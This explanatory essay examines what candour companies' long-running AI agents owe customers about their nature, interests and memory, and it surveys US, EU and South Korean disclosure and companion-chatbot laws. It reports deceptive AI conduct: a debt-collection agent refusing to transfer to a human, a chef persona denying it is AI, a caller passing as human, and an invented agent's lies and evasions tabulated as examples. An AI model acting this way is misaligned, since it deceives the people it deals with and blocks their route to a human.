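# What a company's AI agent owes the people it deals with for months: candour about its nature, its interests and its memory

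## What is a long-running relationship with a company's AI agent, and what is candour in it?

A firm's agent is an AI system that deals with people outside a company on the company's behalf. It answers questions and sends reminders and offers. Newer agents also pursue a goal with the same person for weeks or months, such as a sale, a renewed contract, a late loan payment, a hospital appointment or a gift to a university. The person the agent deals with is the firm's counterpart. The counterpart did not hire the agent, often did not choose to deal with one, and may know it by a first name.

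A customer who has texted with a human sales representative for eight months knows that she is dealing with a person, can guess that the representative earns a commission, and has a rough idea of what people remember and forget. With a company's AI agent, she may be wrong about all three. Candour in such a relationship means not lying or misleading, answering truthfully when asked, and volunteering what the other person needs to know. It covers the agent's nature (it is a machine), its interests (whom it works for and what it is trying to get her to do) and its memory (what the company has stored about her, and who or what can read it). Some American states require certain bots to disclose that they are not human, but that disclosure covers only the agent's nature.

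### Where firms use such agents

Following up with one person for months used to cost too much for most purposes. Prakash (2026) makes the commercial argument in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* that firms gave a task weeks of somebody's time only when the return paid for it, and that agents make many of the previously unprofitable cases worth pursuing. Examples are the customer who leaves because nobody helped her set up the product, and the patient who misses care because the clinic had no staff to track a referral.

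Sierra, which builds customer-facing agents for large companies, launched Horizon for this kind of work in July 2026. Stone (2026), in *Sierra Horizon*, compared Horizon's agents to autonomous account managers. According to Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents*, one early user is an American healthcare provider that uses it to book patients with specialists, which can take dozens of texts and calls. Sierra's *The follow-up is the sale* illustrates how an agent might make a sale. A woman saves a car-insurance quote on a Saturday night, and minutes later "Jamie" texts her, introducing itself as the insurer's AI agent. Jamie checks in on day 4, answers two questions about cover and offers a licensed human representative. It checks in again on day 7, and she buys the policy that night. Salesforce, which makes customer-record software, announced a similar agent for outbound sales, called Hunter,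 in September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, noted that the announcement left open how a company buying Hunter decides what it can do alone and what needs a person's approval.

Customer service is moving the same way. SiriusXM, the audio subscription company, is giving its support agent "Harmony" a customer memory so that it can move from single chats to what Sierra calls lasting, proactive relationships. ADT, the home-security company, started with an agent that answered help-centre questions such as why an alarm is beeping, according to Sierra's *How ADT embraces AI to make every second count*. By the end of 2025, ADT sent every chat to AI first and had routed 23% of that year's calls through AI, MarketBeat reported from the company's earnings call. ADT's executives aim first to cut costs, then to keep more customers, and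 then to sell new services, according to The National CIO Review's *ADT Reports Solid 2025 Results as AI-Powered Smart Home Security Expands*.

In lending, PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) describes AI that arranges late payments within the lender's rules and helps borrowers choose a hardship programme, while staff review cases where the terms are still too high. In debt collection, Futurism, retelling a WIRED story, described how "Eve", a voice agent used by the collector ProCollect, pressed a man to pay $266 that he had already settled with a former landlord. Eve refused to put him through to a human. When he finally reached one, that person confirmed that he had settled the debt.

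The fullest public record of such relationships comes from fundraising. Givzey, a Boston company, supplies universities with "virtual engagement officers", AI fundraisers with a name and an avatar, each of which texts and emails its own portfolio of alumni. William & Mary's is called Wren and Illinois Tech's is called Scarlet. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that Wren sends birthday and holiday greetings, that many donors reply in kind, and that Scarlet appears on a "Meet the Team" web page. Staff steer these agents but don't approve each message. Susan Lewers, the Illinois Tech fundraiser in charge of Scarlet, had "a moment of panic" when she found it had texted a year-end video to its whole portfolio before she had seen the video. Illinois Tech tells donors that Scarlet is not a real person and lets them switch to a human, according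 to Vezner's *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising*. Cleveland State University added a second persona, Adam, after a year with one called Ava, according to its *CSU Welcomes Second Fully Autonomous AI Advancement Team Member*.

Givzey reported $2 million raised across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025, with 0.1% of donors opting out. By 2026 it claimed more than $20 million and 200 partners, according to Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*. These are the company's own figures, and they have no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the same donors would have given in response to a letter. The opt-out rate could be low because donors enjoy the texts or because they ignore them. The deployments do show that some people will keep exchanging greetings with a correspondent they know is a machine.

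### How the agent seems to be one person

A language model takes in text and produces text. Ordinarily its weights, the numbers that training fixed, do not change between conversations, so it keeps nothing of what a customer wrote last month unless other software puts the words back in front of it. Agents without added memory were "forgetting almost everything they learned the moment the conversation ends", in the words of Sierra's *Introducing Agent Data Platform*, the 2025 announcement of its remedy. The continuity comes from the machinery around the model. When a customer's text arrives, roughly this happens:

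1. The firm's software matches the phone number or account to a customer profile.
2. It fetches relevant notes and past messages from the memory record, often along with billing and contract data.
3. It places them in the model's input, together with the firm's instructions: the persona's name and tone, the goal, and the limits on what the agent may offer.
4. The model writes a reply to fit all of that, and the software sends it under the persona's name.
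5. A further process condenses the new messages into notes and adds them to the record.

The last step determines what the agent will later seem to remember. Salesforce's technical documentation, *Agentic Memory*, describes one version. At intervals during a conversation, the system extracts a summary of what happened, profile facts (name, employer, relationships, important dates) and preferences. Each preference has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Preferences a customer states outright score higher than those the software infers, which cannot score above 0.75. Preferences fade unless later conversations reinforce them. Facts persist indefinitely, and so do summaries unless somebody deletes them. New notes are available within seconds. Salesforce says any agent that deals with the same individual can read the facts and preferences, but the same document also lists an access rule under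 which each agent reads only its own data. It does not explain how the two fit together.

An agent's persona is a setting, and Rijo reports that buyers of Salesforce's ready-made agents can rename them. An agent can also run on more than one model. ZenML, in a summary of Sierra's engineering, counts 10 to 15 different models in a single turn of conversation. A firm can replace any of them with a newer one while keeping the same name, phone number and record. Sierra presents this as an advantage, since the firm keeps the customer context while the models improve.

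Sometimes a human employee takes over from the AI. Twilio, a communications-software company, offers a conversation memory shared by human and AI agents, so the employee can read the AI's notes. When both write under the same name, the customer seems to be dealing with a single agent who has an excellent memory.

### Whose agent it is

In agency law, which governs people who act for others, the firm is the principal and the counterpart is the third party. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, caution that software is not an agent in the full legal sense, because it cannot agree to the role and does not face penalties for misconduct. They still use the scheme because computer scientists had mostly modelled an agent and its user and left out the third party.

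A vendor is often involved too, and has its own stake. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a scheme in which a client pays when the agent achieves a result, such as resolving a query, making an upsell or preventing a cancellation, and in most cases pays nothing if the conversation ends unresolved. Sierra describes the incentives as aligned, which is true for Sierra and its client, but the customer who wanted to cancel is not a party to that arrangement.

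An agent that a user sends out on an errand is a different case, because the user has delegated something to it and expects it to be on her side. Wilson (2026), in *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*, describes consumers who are starting to have their own agents compare prices and deal with service providers. The danger is that such an agent's loyalty is divided, since the company that built it may steer it towards its own products or its advertisers'. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues for that reason that developers and deployers should owe users a duty of loyalty. A person dealing with a company's agent has delegated nothing to it. She risks mistaking whose side it is on, and it is harder to say whether she could be owed loyalty at all.

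Whether a behaviour is proper or disloyal can depend on whom the agent works for. Riedl and Desai cite an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models: an assistant representing a seller declines to discuss a competitor's product and points to the seller's own. That assistant is doing its job, but a shopping agent that hid a cheaper offer from the shopper it worked for would be disloyal.

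### Sam and Maria

An invented case can illustrate these distinctions. "Sam" is the texting agent of a national home-security company (not ADT) with annual revenue above $500 million, and Maria is a customer in California.

- **Month 1.** Sam's first message mentions automation once. No later message repeats it.
- **Month 3.** Maria writes that she has lost her job and lives alone. Both facts go into the memory record.
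- **Month 5.** The firm replaces the model behind Sam. Maria sees the same name in the same thread of texts.
- **Month 8.** Sam, which the firm scores on renewals, offers her a three-year contract.

Products already on sale could do all of this. The product page for Sierra's *Horizon* lists a renewal among the outcomes that a firm can assign an agent to work towards for weeks or months. Under Salesforce's scheme, Maria's lost job and her living alone would probably count as profile facts, which do not fade.

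It is unclear whether the contract is bad for Maria. She lives alone, so she may value an alarm more than most customers do, but she has no wage, which is a good reason to avoid a three-year commitment. It is also unclear whether the notes from month 3 shaped the offer in month 8, though they could have. Sierra says Horizon agents learn from earlier interactions "to make the offer that is most likely to be accepted". The offer Maria is most likely to accept may not be the one that suits her.

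### Four degrees of candour

Candour requires at least that the agent not lie. Lying normally means saying something you believe to be false, and philosophers dispute whether a language model believes anything. The standard can still apply to a firm's agent, because people at the firm have beliefs, and they write the instructions, choose the persona and hold the record. If they build a system that makes a statement they know is false, they are lying.

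Not misleading is a stricter standard. It rules out false impressions that come from true sentences, from omissions, or from staging such as a photograph. Answering when asked goes further, because a firm can avoid creating false impressions and still dodge a direct question. Volunteering is the most demanding, since the counterpart may not know that there is anything to ask. Sam could fall short of each in these ways:

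| Degree | Nature | Interests | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lying | "I'm a person, same as you." | "Nobody here tracks whether you renew." | "I don't keep anything you tell me." |
| Not misleading | A staff-style photo beside the name, and pauses that imitate typing | "I've been thinking about what's right for you," ahead of an offer picked for its odds of success | "I remember you telling me about your job," from a model installed two months afterwards |
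| Answering when asked | Maria asks if Sam is human, and the reply changes the subject | She asks who gains if she signs, and the reply lists the contract's features | She asks what the firm has stored, and the reply sends her a link to the home page |
| Volunteering | After month 1, no message says that Sam is an AI, even when she confides in it | The offer in month 8 does not mention that the firm scores Sam on renewals | Nobody tells her in month 3 that her words will go into a lasting record |

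The story as told contains no lie. Its failures are all in the bottom row, though it is debatable whether a single mention of automation, seven months before the offer, still prevents a false impression.

Deployed agents differ in how much they disclose. Jamie's opening text says "AI agent" and names the insurer it works for, but doesn't disclose how anyone measures its success. "Daniel", an AI caller selling property in Australia, did worse. A radio host took several minutes to realise that she was not speaking to a person, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). A human first name and a human-sounding voice were enough to mislead her, with no false statement needed. AI developers usually define honesty as giving accurate information, describing the system's own abilities accurately and expressing uncertainty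 properly. Riedl and Desai observed in 2025 that this definition did not yet include disclosing the principal to third parties.

Volunteering is also the hardest degree to define, because it depends on what the other person needs to know, and that changes over the months. It matters little to Maria that Sam is automated when Sam is reminding her to change a battery. It matters a good deal in month 3, when she is deciding whether to confide in Sam, and Sam's target matters in month 8, when she is deciding whether to sign. People don't expect a human salesperson to mention the commission in every call, and if an agent attached a full statement of its nature, goals and records to every text, readers would soon learn to skip the statement.

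It is less clear whether Maria needs to know about the model swap in month 5. One can argue that she doesn't, because the firm, the goal and the record are the same, and companies update their software all the time. The argument is weaker if the new model is noticeably more persuasive than the old one, or if Maria wrote what she did in month 3 because she thought Sam was a single listener who had come to know her. In that second case, a later text that begins "I remember" would match the record but wrongly imply that the same listener was still writing to her.

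## Which laws make a company's bot say that it is not human?

In the United States, the duty to disclose that a bot is not human comes mostly from state law. States differ on what triggers the duty, so the same text message can be legal in one state and illegal in another. California's first bot statute applies when the firm intends to deceive, Maine's law when a reasonable consumer would probably mistake the bot for a human, New Jersey's when a sales contact begins, and Utah's when the consumer asks. These triggers correspond roughly to the four degrees of candour: California forbids a kind of lying, Maine forbids misleading, Utah requires an answer, and New Jersey requires the firm to volunteer the information.

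The table also includes AB 1609, the customer-service law that California enacted in September 2026, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Coverage | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2019) | Intent to mislead about the bot's identity, in order to deceive | No set time | Online sales and elections | None in the statute itself |
| New Jersey (2020) | Use of a bot to sell or advertise | At the outset | Merchandise, real estate and elections, online | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 |
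| Maine (2025) | A reasonable consumer may take the bot for a human | No set time | All trade and commerce with consumers | Those of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Utah (as amended in 2025) | A clear question; for licensed occupations, any high-risk interaction | When the consumer asks; for licensed occupations, at the start | Consumer transactions and licensed services | Up to $2,500 per violation |
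| California AB 1609 (from 2027) | A reasonable person is likely to take the chatbot for a human | No set time | Customer service by firms with revenue above $500 million | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | A system meant to interact with people, unless its nature is obvious | By the first interaction | Providers of such systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

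### Four state laws

California's bot law is the hardest of these to break. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California only when three conditions hold. Whoever uses the bot must intend to mislead the person about its artificial identity. They must do so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication. The deception must be meant to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that these facts will often be hard to prove. The main obstacle is the second condition, deception about content. A firm that names its agent Sam because customers answer a first name more readily may mislead them about whether Sam is human without deceiving them about the alarm or its price.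 A firm that discloses that its agent is a bot is also not liable under the section.

The statute covers only bots that operate "online", which California defines as on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. An ordinary phone text fits that definition badly, and a voice call fits it even less well. California has an older rule for calls, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). Before an automatic dialling device plays its message, a live human voice must state the nature of the call and the name of the business, ask whether the person consents to hear the message, and say so if the recorded voice is artificial. That wording suits machines that play recordings, and it is unclear whether it covers an agent that holds a conversation.

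Maine dropped the intent test. Under the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), a business may not use a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to trade with a consumer in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to think she is dealing with a human, unless it notifies her clearly and conspicuously that she is not. DLA Piper adds that a plaintiff need not show that anyone was misled or harmed. The law's weak point is that it depends on what a reasonable consumer expects, which will change. The duty to disclose could shrink if most people come to assume that a cheerful text from "Sam" is automated, or grow if bots become harder to tell from people.

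The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) requires disclosure "at the outset of the communication or interaction" whenever an online bot sells or advertises merchandise or real estate, even if nobody could mistake it for a person. It defines a bot as an account whose posts a live person does not "directly" generate, so a firm whose staff steer the agent without writing its messages is still using a bot. The act does not require a support agent to disclose anything until it starts to sell. It also applies only to websites and applications, so although it covers real estate, it would not cover "Daniel", the AI caller that sold Australian property by phone.

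Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) normally requires a supplier to tell a consumer that she is dealing with generative AI only if she makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know. "Am I talking to a real person?" would presumably count, but "You're quick tonight, do you ever sleep?" probably would not, even though a customer who writes it may be wondering whether she is talking to a person.

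Utah is stricter with regulated occupations, which need a licence or certificate under the state's Department of Commerce. In high-risk interactions, a professional must prominently disclose the use of AI without being asked. Such interactions include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personalised advice, such as medical or legal advice, that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The professional must make the disclosure aloud at the start of a spoken interaction and in writing before a written one.

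Utah also offers a safe harbour, under which it will not take enforcement action over a failure to disclose if the AI itself clearly discloses what it is "at the outset of any interaction" and "throughout the interaction". This gives a firm a reason to disclose before anyone asks, although the statute requires disclosure only on request. A firm accused of violating Utah's consumer-protection statutes cannot use the defence that generative AI made the offending statement. These rules may be temporary. Utah's legislature moved the automatic repeal of its AI policy act from May 2025 to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

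The general law against deceptive trade practices backs up all four. DLA Piper reads the Federal Trade Commission Act as requiring disclosure when the chatbot's presence is unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about a product. State deception laws work the same way, so a firm may not pass its agent off as an employee even in a state with no bot law.

Most of these rules probably don't cover the university fundraisers, and none of the four statutes clearly requires a university to tell donors that its fundraiser is an AI. An agent that asks a graduate for a gift is not selling merchandise, real estate or a service, and the gift is hard to describe as a purchase.

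### AB 410, which would have covered every bot

California came close to adopting a simpler and broader rule. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have applied to any bot that a reasonable person could believe to be human, whatever its purpose. Whoever used the bot would have had to ensure that it said it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, truthfully answered any later question about whether it was one, and did not try to mislead anyone about what it was. Each violation would have carried a $1,000 civil penalty.

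The duty to answer truthfully matters because a bot that discloses in one place that it is AI can deny it in another. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes WIRED's test of chatbots that Meta had modelled on celebrities. A line under each avatar said that AI generated the messages. When WIRED asked a chef character called Max whether it was an AI, it replied: "No AI here, just good ol' fashioned culinary love." If a bot with a similar label denied being AI while selling something, the 2019 law might still protect its owner, because disclosure is a defence and the section does not deal with later denials.

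The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 in July. Microsoft supported it. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, had opposed an earlier version because of its definitions, but the Judiciary Committee knew of no opponents by July. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 29 August, and it went no further. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) raises only the cost to the state: new civil penalties could bring more cases to court, where staff for an eight-hour day cost about $10,500, and a run of similar bills could add to the justice department's workload.

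### AB 1609, for very large firms

A year later California enacted a narrower disclosure rule as part of AB 1609, a law about reaching a human, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses that provide goods and services to customers and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and that a firm uses for service or support connected with a sale or delivery, including service to prospective customers.

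The law prohibits a covered firm from representing that such a chatbot is human, even if the firm disclosed the truth earlier. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the firm must also disclose, clearly and conspicuously, that the chatbot "is artificially generated and not human". The disclosure has to appear in the medium the chatbot uses, so a line in the website's terms would not be enough for an agent that texts.

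These rules ban a false answer to "Are you human?" but, unlike AB 410, do not expressly require a true one. An agent that changed the subject would break them only if a reasonable person would probably conclude that it was human.

Most of the statute concerns customers' access to a human agent. During regular business hours, a covered firm must give customers a simple way to request one, using ordinary commands, menu choices or spoken requests. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A firm with a customer-service phone line must post the number on its website, but the statute does not require firms to set up a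 phone line.

This could help someone who has dealt with an agent for months more than the label does, because it gives her a way to stop dealing with the agent. AB 1609 would forbid covered firms from blocking that option during business hours, as the debt-collection agent "Eve" did.

The exemptions are substantial:

- telephone and water services that comply with specified orders of the state's utilities commission
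- lines solely for employees or for dealings between organisations
- consumer reporting agencies
- hospitals, for almost everything that concerns care or payment, including appointment scheduling, referrals and billing
- services with a free option, which the definition of "services" leaves out

The hospital exemption would cover a California hospital that used an agent such as Sierra's Horizon to book patients with specialists. The law also excuses a firm that cannot comply because of an emergency, an outage or something else beyond its reasonable control.

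Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

Business groups fought AB 1609 hard, mostly over its time limits. The CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state chamber of commerce and 18 other groups, argued that these limits would push staff to value speed over care and make it harder to prioritize urgent calls. The coalition wanted firms to be able to try the chatbot first and provide a human only if it failed. It also wanted prospective customers removed from the bill's coverage, a $2,500 penalty for a first violation, and a chance to correct the problem before paying. It got none of these changes, though it did get named outages added to the bill's list of excuses. InternetWorks, a trade group whose objections appear in the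 California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), argued that offering a helpful chatbot would trigger costly staffing duties, so firms would fall back on static help pages. That is a serious point for a smaller service, though the $500 million threshold and the exclusion of free services weaken it.

The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an early draft that allowed only five minutes to reach a human. It also pointed out that firms would not have to log response times, so the attorney general would have to prove delays from consumer complaints. The final law allows more time but still requires no log. Reason wanted to keep the disclosure rule, and the CalChamber letter does not object to it. A union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the law, whose main expense is wages for the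 people who must answer.

An amendment that the coalition requested has left it unclear how fully the law protects prospective customers. The law defines a customer as someone living in California and determines residence by her "account address", but a person who has only saved an insurance quote may have no account. The identity rules probably still protect her, because the definition of a chatbot plainly includes service to prospective customers and the disclosure test refers to "a reasonable person", but her right to reach a human is less certain.

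### Colorado, the European Union and South Korea

Colorado's original AI Act required companies to tell consumers that they were interacting with an AI system unless this was obvious. DLA Piper read the requirement as limited to high-risk interactions, such as those bearing on decisions about jobs, housing, insurance or healthcare. On that reading, it would have covered an insurer's agent but not a home-security firm's. The state replaced the Act with SB 26-189 in 2026.

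Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It took effect even though penalties for high-risk AI were on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). Providers must build AI systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI (SCL, 2026, *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*). This does not apply where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. People must be told no later than their first interaction.

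The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. That may be a vendor such as Sierra, or the firm itself if it puts its own brand on the agent. Fines reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher (John, 2026, *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*). The American statutes put the duty on the business that uses the bot.

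The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), they will be formally adopted only when all the translations are ready. The duties in Article 50 do not depend on that adoption.

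South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI. Fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. Like the EU, South Korea makes notice the default, so customers don't have to suspect they are dealing with AI before they are told.

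### The free-speech objection

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. When New Jersey was considering its bot bill, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported questions about what would count as political speech and whether disclosure would take away people's anonymity online. Toni Massaro, a constitutional scholar, called the bill thoughtful but said it had "legal perils". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised the First Amendment objection again over AB 410, arguing that a rule for all bots, and not only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant public interest and is unconstitutional. On this view, a rule about what a chatbot must say is a rule about what the people who write it must say.

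The California Assembly's privacy committee gave three replies to the free-speech objection to AB 410. First, constitutional rights belong to people, and a language model's output may be only loosely connected to anything a person chose to express. The committee relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett made a similar suggestion, but it conceded that some bots follow a person's message so closely that the rule could affect that person's rights. Second, courts review disclosure rules less strictly than other restrictions on speech and routinely uphold them, and AB 410 let a bot discuss anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. Third, people have a strong interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human.

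The first part of the reply is weak for a firm's agent. The firm chooses the persona, sets the goal and limits the offers, so a sales text from Sam is close to being the firm's own speech. But if it is the firm's speech, it is advertising, and since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985, the Supreme Court has let states require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising under a fairly lenient test. "This is an AI" looks like such a disclosure. The objection is therefore stronger against a law like AB 410, which would also have covered satire and political argument, than against New Jersey's sales rule or AB 1609.

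### Enforcement so far

Neither DLA Piper's survey nor *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, by the law firm Wiley, reports any case brought under the general bot statutes, although California's has been in force for more than seven years. Maine's dates only from September 2025 and AB 1609 has not taken effect, so the lack of cases under those two means little. The lack of cases in California is more significant. The state's intent test is hard to meet, and its statute has no penalty of its own, so prosecutors have to use general consumer law. AB 410 would have fixed both problems.

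These laws are also hard to enforce, because a customer who never realises that Sam is a machine has no reason to complain. The people best placed to notice are employees, journalists and regulators who test the bots themselves.

It is also unclear how large the penalties could become. CalChamber asked California not to count violations by customer, interaction or call, but the enacted text does not specify whether they can be counted that way. A firm that misled 1,000 customers could owe up to $9,995,000 under AB 1609 if a court treated each customer as a separate violation, but $5,000, a negligible sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, if it treated one badly designed agent as one violation.

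### Sam's first message and the seven months after it

Maria never asked whether Sam was human, so a lot depends on how Sam worded its only mention of automation, in month 1. "Automated messages from Sam at your alarm company" could describe a human employee's scheduled texts. Maine requires notice that the consumer is not engaging with a human, and AB 1609 requires the firm to disclose that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. Suppose, in the firm's favour, that Sam wrote, "I'm Sam, an AI assistant."

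California's 2019 law does not help Maria. The firm disclosed that Sam was a bot, which is a defence, and nothing in the story shows that the firm intended to deceive her about the content of the offer. AB 410 would not have helped her either, because Sam disclosed at first contact and she never asked it a question that it could have evaded.

Whether the firm violates AB 1609 is less clear. The firm is big enough for the law to apply and Sam never claims to be human, so the answer depends on whether a reasonable person in Maria's position is likely to be misled. The firm would say that it told her Sam is not human. A prosecutor could answer that the test applies to a person "interacting" with the chatbot, and that by month 8 Maria is interacting with a friendly correspondent whose only disclosure is hundreds of lines up the thread. The text supports either reading. Maria could at least ask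 for a human before signing, and the firm would have to try to provide one.

If Maria lived in Maine, the argument would be much the same, but her case would be slightly stronger, because Maine's test is whether the firm's conduct "may" mislead, while California's is whether it is "likely" to. In Utah, the firm would not have to tell her that Sam is a bot until she asked. If she asked clearly and Sam evaded the question, the month-1 message would not qualify the firm for the safe harbour, which requires disclosure throughout the interaction.

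Sam's silence is riskiest for the firm in New Jersey. If Sam's first message only helped her set up the alarm, the sales rule did not yet apply. The offer in month 8 is a sale, and the act requires disclosure at the outset of "the communication or interaction". If the offer is a new communication, Sam needed to disclose again and did not, but if the eight-month thread is one interaction, the first message was enough. The firm could also argue that phone texts are not "online", or that a monitoring contract is not "merchandise", which the act does not define.

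In the EU, a clear disclosure in the bot's first message meets Article 50's deadline, and the article sets no date for a reminder. The company would also satisfy South Korea's advance-notice rule in the first month.

Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) makes a mental health chatbot say again that it is not human at the start of any interaction if the user has been away for more than seven days. If that rule had covered alarm companies, Sam would have had to identify itself again each time Maria came back after more than a week away.

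## Do the laws on companion chatbots reach an agent that works for a firm?

A companion chatbot is, roughly, one that can keep up a human-like relationship with a person over many conversations. Twelve American states had passed laws on such chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Tobey and colleagues say the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect from 2027. All twelve require the operator, the business that makes the chatbot available to the public, to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

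When legislators wrote the companion chatbot laws, they were thinking mainly of teenagers who confide in such products, not of alarm companies. But apart from Utah's seven-day rule for mental health chatbots, these are the only disclosure laws written for lasting relationships. Most of them apply because of the relationship that develops between a person and a bot, and several require the bot to repeat its disclosure. The general bot laws, including California's AB 1609, apply to a sale or a conversation and set no time for a second notice.

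The stakes for a firm are also higher under the companion chatbot laws. Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

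### What makes a bot a companion

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems designed to simulate "a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and sustaining "an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user". A system must do all three. Any agent with a memory record does the first, so coverage depends mostly on whether it asks the emotional questions. The law does not cover an agent that remembers Maria's lost job but never brings up her feelings.

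California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the privacy think tank FPF, calls this slightly broader than New York's definition because it does not mention retained history or unsolicited prompts. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also leaves out social needs, so human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship are enough.

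Oregon follows New York's model of three behaviours. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska depart furthest from that model by regulating any conversational AI service open to the general public that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not a relationship develops.

Suppose that a week after Maria writes that she has lost her job, Sam texts her, "How are you coping?" That is an unprompted emotional question. If Sam had asked it in reply to her news, the firm could have called it a direct response, which New York does not count. One question is hardly an ongoing personal dialogue, but if Maria answers and Sam returns to the subject every few weeks, all three elements are present. The firm would then argue from the word "designed" that it built Sam to renew contracts, not to be a friend. That argument is weak, because a firm can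 design an agent to simulate friendship in order to renew contracts.

Sam easily meets the basic definition of a companion chatbot in California and Washington, because it has a first name, writes like a person and has kept up contact for eight months. Whether those states' laws apply to it depends almost entirely on their exceptions for business bots.

### When the bot has to disclose again

New York requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours if it continues. Washington requires one at the beginning and at least every three hours, or every hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. Connecticut's timing is similar. California and Oregon set no schedule for adults. Operators there must give notice if a reasonable person would take the bot for a human, and only minors get a reminder every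 three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break.

The three-hour timers measure a single long session, such as an evening spent talking to a companion app from eight until midnight. If Maria and Sam instead text twice a week for about five minutes each time, they have about 70 exchanges in eight months, which add up to less than six hours. No single exchange comes near three hours, so the timer never triggers a repeat notice.

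Any second notice would therefore have to come from the rule on notice at the start of an interaction, so it matters what counts as one. If the whole eight-month thread is one interaction, Sam's message in month 1 was enough. Washington's definition suggests otherwise, since a relationship "across multiple interactions" must be longer than any one of them. Wiley's survey and Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, another law firm's guide, both read the statute as requiring notice at the start of each interaction. The firm could respond that an earlier version, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, also required notice "whenever the user engages in a new session", and the final text does not. Legislators may have dropped those words as redundant, or because they wanted fewer notices.

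This is what Maria would receive if each law covered Sam and each exchange fell on a different day:

| State | Rule for adults | Notices in 70 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Start of an interaction, at most once a day; every three hours after that | About 70 |
| Washington | Start of the interaction; every three hours after that | About 70, or 1 if the thread is a single interaction |
| California and Oregon | When a reasonable person would take the bot for a human | No fixed number |
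| Colorado (draft rules of August 2026) | First interaction of each calendar day; every three hours after that; whenever the user asks | About 70, plus answers to her questions |

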